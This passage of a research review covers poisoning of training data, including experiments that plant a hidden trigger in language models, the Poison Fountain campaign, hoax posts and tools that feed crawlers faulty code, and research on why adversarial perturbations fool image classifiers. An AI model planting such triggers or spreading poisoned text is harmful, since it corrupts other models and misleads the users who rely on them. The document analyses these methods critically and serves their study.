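Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a second copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The clean examples were number lists for other users. In another experiment, they trained a model on 19th-century bird names that are no longer in use, which can lead a model to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in that century. The clean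 examples were bird names still in use.

| Poisoned examples | Planted behaviour | Rate with poison alone | Rate after adding clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | Answers Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% (100,000 clean lists) |
| 600 old bird names | Answers Michael in a 19th-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% (20,000 current names) |
| 500 patched digits | Labels other patched digits "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% (9,000 clean digits) |

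The second row is less certain than the others, because another language model graded the answers leniently. Extra training time doesn't explain the result in the first row, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

The researchers summarise the effect in a formula derived from a linear model with two features, one for the task and one for the trigger. With the constants they chose for illustration, it is

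strength = 1 / (1 + 1,500/p + 1,500/(50 + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the strength is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, it is 0.06, so a minimum count still matters. Unrelated clean data, with q = 0, has no effect. In the German experiment, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions did bring the rate back to zero.

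The formula doesn't cover every case, since a second model, Gemma, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The tests also covered only the digit classifier and two small language models. The finding still matters for screening, because a developer who trains a test model on one suspicious batch and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch is harmless when combined with the rest of the data. Souly and colleagues' models probably had the contrast they needed from the start, since nearly all their training text was ordinary writing without the trigger.

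### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group of anonymous organisers launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage AI systems by giving web crawlers faulty text. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, reports that five people were involved, some of whom worked for major American AI companies. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisers describe machine intelligence on the project's website as a threat to the human species and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One organiser argued that regulation could no longer stop the technology and said, "What's left is weapons." The project supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors.

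Research on small amounts of poison inspired the campaign, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Red Hot Cyber identifies that research as the October 2025 study by Anthropic and others (Souly and colleagues). But that study does not support the campaign's aim. It used 250 documents to train models to give the same response to one rare phrase, and the models behaved normally when the phrase was absent. Faulty code without a trigger is closer to the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured, which depends on the poison's share of the training data. To make up even 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the campaign would have to get 10 billion tokens past the developers' filters, or about six million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

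The campaign could do more harm on narrow subjects. If only a few hundred web pages discuss some little-used programming tool, a few hundred faulty ones could rival them. This too is an inference, and the reports on Poison Fountain include no measurements of damage to any model.

Developers also choose what to keep from a crawl, though Landymore considered it an open question whether they could easily remove the poison. They can run code to test it, which catches crude mistakes but may miss subtle ones. They can also block a known source, but the campaign makes this harder by spreading its text over many websites. Carlini and colleagues had suggested trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, but such a rule gives less protection against a campaign with many volunteers.

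Other programmers have built tools that use the supply. *Miasma* is a server that sends crawlers faulty text along with links that lead back to more of it. Its documentation tells website owners that AI companies "are already stealing your work". *Discourse Poison Fountain* adds poisoned pages to online forums. By default, it also lists those pages in robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages. Search engines, researchers and AI companies that respect the file never collect the poison, so with this setting the tool can damage only models whose developers ignore such requests.

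### False news and bystanders

The clearest sign of any effect comes from another part of the movement, which spreads invented facts instead of faulty code. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members write posts that look like first-hand accounts, which AI developers particularly want. One running joke was that the American vice president, J. D. Vance, had died of rabies.

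In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo produced an AI-written answer falsely stating that Vance had died of rabies after infecting President Trump, who had also died. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributed the mistake partly to the hoax campaign and partly to the software's poor handling of its sources. The incident is evidence that a hoax can reach users, but only weak evidence that it poisoned a model's training data. An AI search tool reads web pages while it prepares an answer, so a false page can mislead it without changing the model's weights. Few pages contradicted the hoax, because before it spread nobody had a reason to write that Vance did not have rabies.

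This misled users of a search engine, who had no part in collecting anyone's data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage" and called poisoning both a form of protest and a security concern. Faulty code could cause similar harm if a model repeated it to a programmer who used it without testing it.

Writers disagree about whether poisoning counts as civil disobedience. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, cites an article in The Conversation that raised the question and pointed out that poisoners' motives need not be criminal, but doubts that poisoning is resistance at all. A trick once led Google's AI search summaries to describe a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski argues that such tricks expose a system's weaknesses but are hard to see as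 resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text.

Philosophers usually define civil disobedience as an open breach of the law, meant to change a law or policy, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain fits this definition poorly, since its organisers are anonymous, its links are hidden and its stated aim is to cause damage. A website owner who publishes a request to stay away and poisons only the crawlers that ignore it has a better case, though more as self-defence than as civil disobedience. People who invent a politician's death can't claim self-defence, because the false story reaches anyone who searches for the politician's name.

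## Why small changes fool classifiers, and how machine categories differ from human ones

Poisoning works because training fits a network to whatever data it receives. Adversarial examples are harder to explain, because they also fool networks trained on clean photographs with correct labels. The linearity argument of 2014 explains how many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the network's score. It doesn't explain what the network is responding to, or why separately trained networks often respond to the same change.

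### Patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network fooled by an adversarial example is responding to a real pattern in the data. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so a faint pattern in the pixels is as useful to the network as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well.

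Their definitions cover two categories, with a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature f(x) scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any allowed change δ can produce

A useful feature is robust if its usefulness under attack is still positive, and non-robust if an attacker can push it below zero. Suppose cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1. Ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, so its usefulness under attack is 0.5. A faint texture has a usefulness of 0.8, but the attacker can shift it by 1, which gives −0.2. Ordinary training makes a network rely more on the texture because it is the better predictor, but under attack the texture points to the wrong animal. Two networks trained on similar photographs would both learn to use the texture, which would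 explain why attacks transfer between them.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training photograph a new label at random, then altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it under that label. For example, a photograph of a dog might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, then added to a new training set with the label "cat". About nine in ten of the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on this set correctly classified 63% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training.

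In a stricter version, every photograph from one category got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes from this set would mislabel ordinary photographs of dogs. The fresh network still got 44% of the test photographs right, so it must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though the visible shapes conflicted with them.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures was considerably robust, although its training included no attacks. When they used an ordinary network to compute the features instead, the new network was accurate on unaltered images but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training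 data, not only on the training method.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature useless, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards each picture's new label, and a network can learn from that weak, consistent signal. A simple classifier limited to ten robust features scored 23.5% after training on the set with random labels. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the score on a different set of photographs.) On the stricter set it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, because a shift of 0.1 leaves the feature pointing to the wrong label, so the 44% is the better evidence.

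Other critics showed that the explanation is incomplete. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but argue that an attacker could still exploit the useful non-robust features even if every bug were removed.

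Researchers also disagree about how strange these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the features are much less useful when networks learn from images without labels. If so, many of them may be shortcuts for one kind of training rather than general facts about cats and dogs.

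### More features than dimensions

Another explanation is based on how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, and researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. ResNet-18's last inner layer outputs 512 numbers, but the network has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories. At most 512 directions in that space can all be at right angles to one another, so some of the directions for the 1,000 categories must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Superposition works on ordinary images because each contains only a few of the features.

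When directions overlap, each feature's reading includes some of the others:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (overlap of i and j)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An ordinary picture contains five of them at strength 1, which adds at most 0.25 to the "cat" reading. The network can learn to ignore readings that small. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real cat would.

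In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, in which a network stores features as overlapping patterns, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. They used 30 small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred, because networks pack rare features more densely. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In one pair of networks they compared, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

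The evidence from full-size networks is less direct, because nobody can count their features. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time. The autoencoder worked better on robust versions of ResNet-18, as expected if those versions have less superposition. Images altered by projected gradient descent, the attack with many small steps, activated an average of 351 of the autoencoder's features at the last layer, compared with 126 for ordinary images. But images from the single-step attack activated only 128. Single-step attacks often fool undefended networks too, so a successful attack may not need to activate many extra features.

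Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study first released in October 2025, made more precise predictions. They used small networks trained on artificial data, for which they could calculate the true category after any change. If the layer assigns direction wⱼ to the true category and wₖ to the wrong one, the best attack changes each input in proportion to

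(direction of that input) · (wₖ − wⱼ)

The changes that projected gradient descent found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions. When the layer had room for every category, all 1,000 attacks failed.

The same networks suggest why an attack made for one network can also fool another. When features occurred independently in the training data, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The networks arranged features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred, when the features occurred together in a strong, regular pattern. Photographs contain many such patterns, which may be why networks trained on them share weaknesses.

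Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and limited the last inner layer to between two and ten numbers. An attack that makes a classifier mistake a truck for a car also shifts its scores for horse, ship and the other categories. The overlap between category directions predicted these side effects well when the layer had two numbers (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten, one for each category (0.16). Undefended CIFAR-10 networks with plenty of room in their last layer are still easy to fool, so overlap in that layer can't be the main reason. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which the main tests did not measure. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

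The two explanations could be complementary, since one concerns which patterns the data contains and the other how networks store them. Elimadi (2026) tried to connect them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using small networks that stored 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every test, even where ordinary networks kept all 100. With fewer features to store, there was less superposition. However, the attack's budget was roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the set-up nearly guaranteed this result. It doesn't show that the non-robust features of photographs behave the same way.

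Researchers still disagree about whether a feature is fragile because of the pattern itself or because of how the network stores it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a faint texture is fragile because a small change in the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stored it at right angles to the directions that decide the category. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled photographs, suggesting that a new network can learn from the alterations because they activate combinations of real, useful features. To distinguish between these accounts, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition throughout a full-size network without changing its training data, and they have no method for doing so.

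### The size of a category

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) considered every possible image that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and asked in how many independent directions those images vary. To collect examples, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%.

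One of their measures is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along directions at right angles to one another, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio of ten equal variances is 10, and the ratio is close to 1 when one variance is much larger than the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the maximum ratio is 3,072. The images that a standard network confidently assigned to a category had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that category. A measure based on the distances between neighbouring images gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, where the maximum participation ratio is 150,528, the ratio was over 130,000 for the network's images and about 20 for photographs.

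A category that extends in nearly every direction is close to everything. Suppose all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Two random values differ by a squared amount that averages 1/6, so two random images are a squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512 apart. If a category extends in d directions, moving along those directions brings the image closer to it at no cost, as long as the category is wide enough. Salvatore and colleagues model the category as an ellipsoid and give the average squared distance from a random image as approximately

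(3,072 − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. In their example the radii range from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3.

| Directions in which the category extends | First term | Second term | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 508.7 | 0 | 509 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 0 | 262 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 10.8 | 13 |

The simulation gives about 50 for an ellipsoid that extends in all directions. The formula gives a lower figure because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, and more random images fall outside an ellipsoid's narrow sides. Either way, the category comes much closer. But an attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3, so this simple model doesn't fully explain why such small changes succeed. The distances measured for fragile networks are much shorter than the model's and approach zero.

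The researchers predicted that more robust networks would have categories with fewer dimensions, and they found this when they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still 25 times that of photographs. For most networks, the images collected in this way looked like static. In the most robust ones, the categories with the fewest dimensions produced a few images that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

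This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method links the two quantities. Each search starts from static, which has a participation ratio near the maximum, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its images are still almost pure static and have a high participation ratio. A robust network needs larger changes, which replace more of the static. The two quantities could therefore both be measures of fragility, and the correlation doesn't show that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust.

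The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's figure comes from strange images that it classifies as cats, while the human figure comes from photographs of cats. People also recognise cats in cartoons, in the wrong colours and through bad television reception. Averaging each photograph with its own random static would leave many of the cats recognisable. If pixel values in the photographs typically vary by a quarter of their range, this would raise the participation ratio from 10 to about 54. It would also raise the number of independent directions to all 3,072, because static can vary in every one of them. A fairer test would start from static and collect images that people accept as cats, as the researchers did for the networks. The gap might then shrink a great deal, although people would probably still reject the static that a standard network classifies as a cat with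 high confidence.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) showed the same over-acceptance with real photographs. He made large changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, designed to preserve the network's label, until the images looked like coloured noise. The attacked network still gave every image its original label, but a second network recognised only 48.5% of them. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. Only five people took part in the human test, so most of the evidence that the images had become hard to recognise comes from the second network.

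### Showing the images to people

People seem immune to adversarial examples, but most demonstrations let them look at the picture for as long as they like and describe it freely. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google limited the viewing time. They designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, with changes of up to 32/255, and added a processing step that imitates the blur at the edges of human vision. Participants saw each picture for 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog or spider and snake.

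People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on control pictures, which were the same photographs with the perturbation turned upside down and so contained just as much visual noise. In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two categories people could choose from, and they chose more often than chance the one the perturbation was designed to suggest. The effect was modest, and the perturbations were four times as large as the usual 8/255.

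In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested whether people could guess how a network would label an image. They showed participants 48 of the meaningless "fooling images" that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, and asked them to choose between the network's label and a random alternative for each. People chose the network's label about three quarters of the time, and 98% of participants did so more often than chance.

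Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2020 that counting the participants who beat chance exaggerates how much people agreed with the network. When Zhou and Firestone offered all 48 labels at once, average agreement was only about 10%, where guessing would give 2%. If people knew the network's answer for some images and guessed at random for the rest, then 75% agreement with two labels means they knew about half the answers, while 10% with 48 labels means they knew about 8%. A patch of red stitching can be enough for someone to choose "baseball" over one random alternative, even if the image doesn't look like a baseball. In their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement depended heavily on the choice of images and labels, and vanished for images made by some standard methods.

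These fooling images are far from any photograph, so neither study shows whether people notice small perturbations. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested that in 2023, giving participants no time limit. They altered one photograph in two ways, for example towards "cat" and towards "truck", and asked which version looked more like a cat. Neither did, but even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255, people chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The difference was only a few percentage points, whereas the same perturbation can completely reverse a network's answer.

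*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related study by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. Gaziv's team found that small perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can change how people classify pictures, while perturbations made with standard networks don't. The two findings are compatible, because a forced comparison can reveal a bias too small to change what somebody calls the picture.

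Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that an attack with changes of at most 8/255 made an unusually robust system label a house "road" and the sea "mountain". A lecture audience, given a short list of categories, mostly agreed with the wrong labels. If people also see a road, it is unclear whether the system made a mistake. The test involved only two small pictures and an informal poll, but it suggests that some "successful" attacks on robust classifiers change what a picture shows.

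To find pictures that would divide people, Wei and colleagues generated 20,000 images of digits near the boundaries where networks switch from one answer to another, and analysed the answers of 246 participants. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed about many of these images, but nearly everyone chose the same digit for others. One network's uncertainty barely predicted which images people would disagree about, with a correlation of 0.08. After further training on people's answers, the correlation was 0.74. Networks can therefore learn which images people are unsure about, but they don't learn this from ordinary labels.

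### Robust classifiers and human categories

If the non-robust features are the ones people ignore, removing them should make a classifier's categories more like human ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Taking two classifiers at a time, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two would confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. The generator kept the pictures from turning into static.

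They made 1,008 pictures this way and showed them to 60 people. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between the two categories the classifiers had given. A classifier's answer matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only about half the time.

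The average of 50% follows from the design. The two classifiers give opposite answers to every picture, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person. But all four classifiers did equally badly, which the design did not determine. If one of them had shared people's categories, it would have matched their answers about 86% of the time, and the classifiers opposing it would have fallen below 50%.

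For a fairer comparison, the researchers then tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, these agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that resisted attacks best did not agree with people more often than the others did. The pictures are unusual, and all the classifiers had been trained or tested against one kind of perturbation, with a limit of 4/255. Adversarial training controls a network's answers within that distance of real photographs, and most of these pictures probably lie outside it. A classifier can therefore be robust near every photograph it was trained on and still have boundaries in the wrong places further away.

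Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, directly measured where people and ordinary classifiers place the boundary between ducks and rabbits. They made 300 pictures by mixing an image generator's text features for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two animals. The researchers calculated the mixture at which each person was equally likely to give either answer, then did the same for eight ImageNet classifiers.

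| Observer | Share of "rabbit" in the mixture at which answers were evenly split | 
|---|---|
| People | 47% to 49% |
| Eight classifiers | 36% to 46% |

The ranges cover six settings of how strictly the generator followed the mixture. Both people and classifiers answered "rabbit" for some mixtures that were less than half rabbit, but the classifiers needed a smaller share of rabbit to do so. Most classifiers also switched more abruptly than people from one answer to the other. A second series with elephants and rabbits gave similar but smaller differences for most classifiers.

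Some of the bias may come from ImageNet's list of categories. To score "duck", the researchers averaged a classifier's confidence in two categories, drakes and red-breasted mergansers. A brown female duck fits neither well, while the three categories used for "rabbit" cover most rabbits. The midpoint also comes from the generator's text features, which are not a definitive measure of what is halfway between a duck and a rabbit. People and classifiers do differ on these pictures, but the difference could reflect the labels available to the classifiers as much as the way the classifiers process images.

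### Errors, regularities or artefacts

A machine's category may still be useful when people disagree with it. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that some of the patterns behind adversarial examples may be artefacts rather than "bugs" or "features". Artefacts arise from the interaction between an instrument and the thing it records. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is neither an object in the scene nor a fault in the camera. It misleads anyone who takes it for an object, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun is. Buckner thinks scientists might lose useful information if they discard every pattern they can't see, and might be misled if they trust such patterns without understanding them.

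Buckner connected this with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two predict different colours for the first emerald examined after the date. People expect it to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies preferring one category to the other.

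A classifier's version of "cat" raises a similar problem, because we can't distinguish it from the human category using ordinary test photographs. Goodman's answer was that people should prefer categories with a long record of successful predictions, which he called entrenched. The human category "cat" has such a record, unlike the faint textures a network relies on. But this shows only that the network's category is new, and a new category could still make better predictions, as new scientific terms sometimes do.

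One objection to Buckner's argument is that people have already decided what "cat" means, so a network that labels an altered dog "cat" is wrong, even if the pattern it detected is present in every photograph of a cat. His argument is stronger where people don't know the answer in advance. One of his examples is protein folding, where a network might detect real regularities too complicated for a person to see, and experiments can check its predictions.

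Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting non-robust features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. They also argue that these features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks shrink their entire categories instead of only ignoring particular patterns. The first point is about what researchers should aim for, so it doesn't contradict Buckner, who asked what the patterns are. The second depends on their comparison of 18 networks, which has the weaknesses described above.

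It is also unclear how widely the useful patterns hold. Ilyas and colleagues showed that they predict the labels of new photographs, but those photographs came from the same collection as the training images. If people who photograph cats tend to use different cameras or file settings from people who photograph lorries, traces of the equipment would predict the labels just as well, despite having nothing to do with cats. Superposition could produce a different kind of artefact, since the false "cat" reading in the earlier example comes from how the network stores its features and corresponds to nothing in the picture. Nakkiran's examples fool only one network, and a new network trained on them learns nothing from them, so there is little reason to call them anything but errors.
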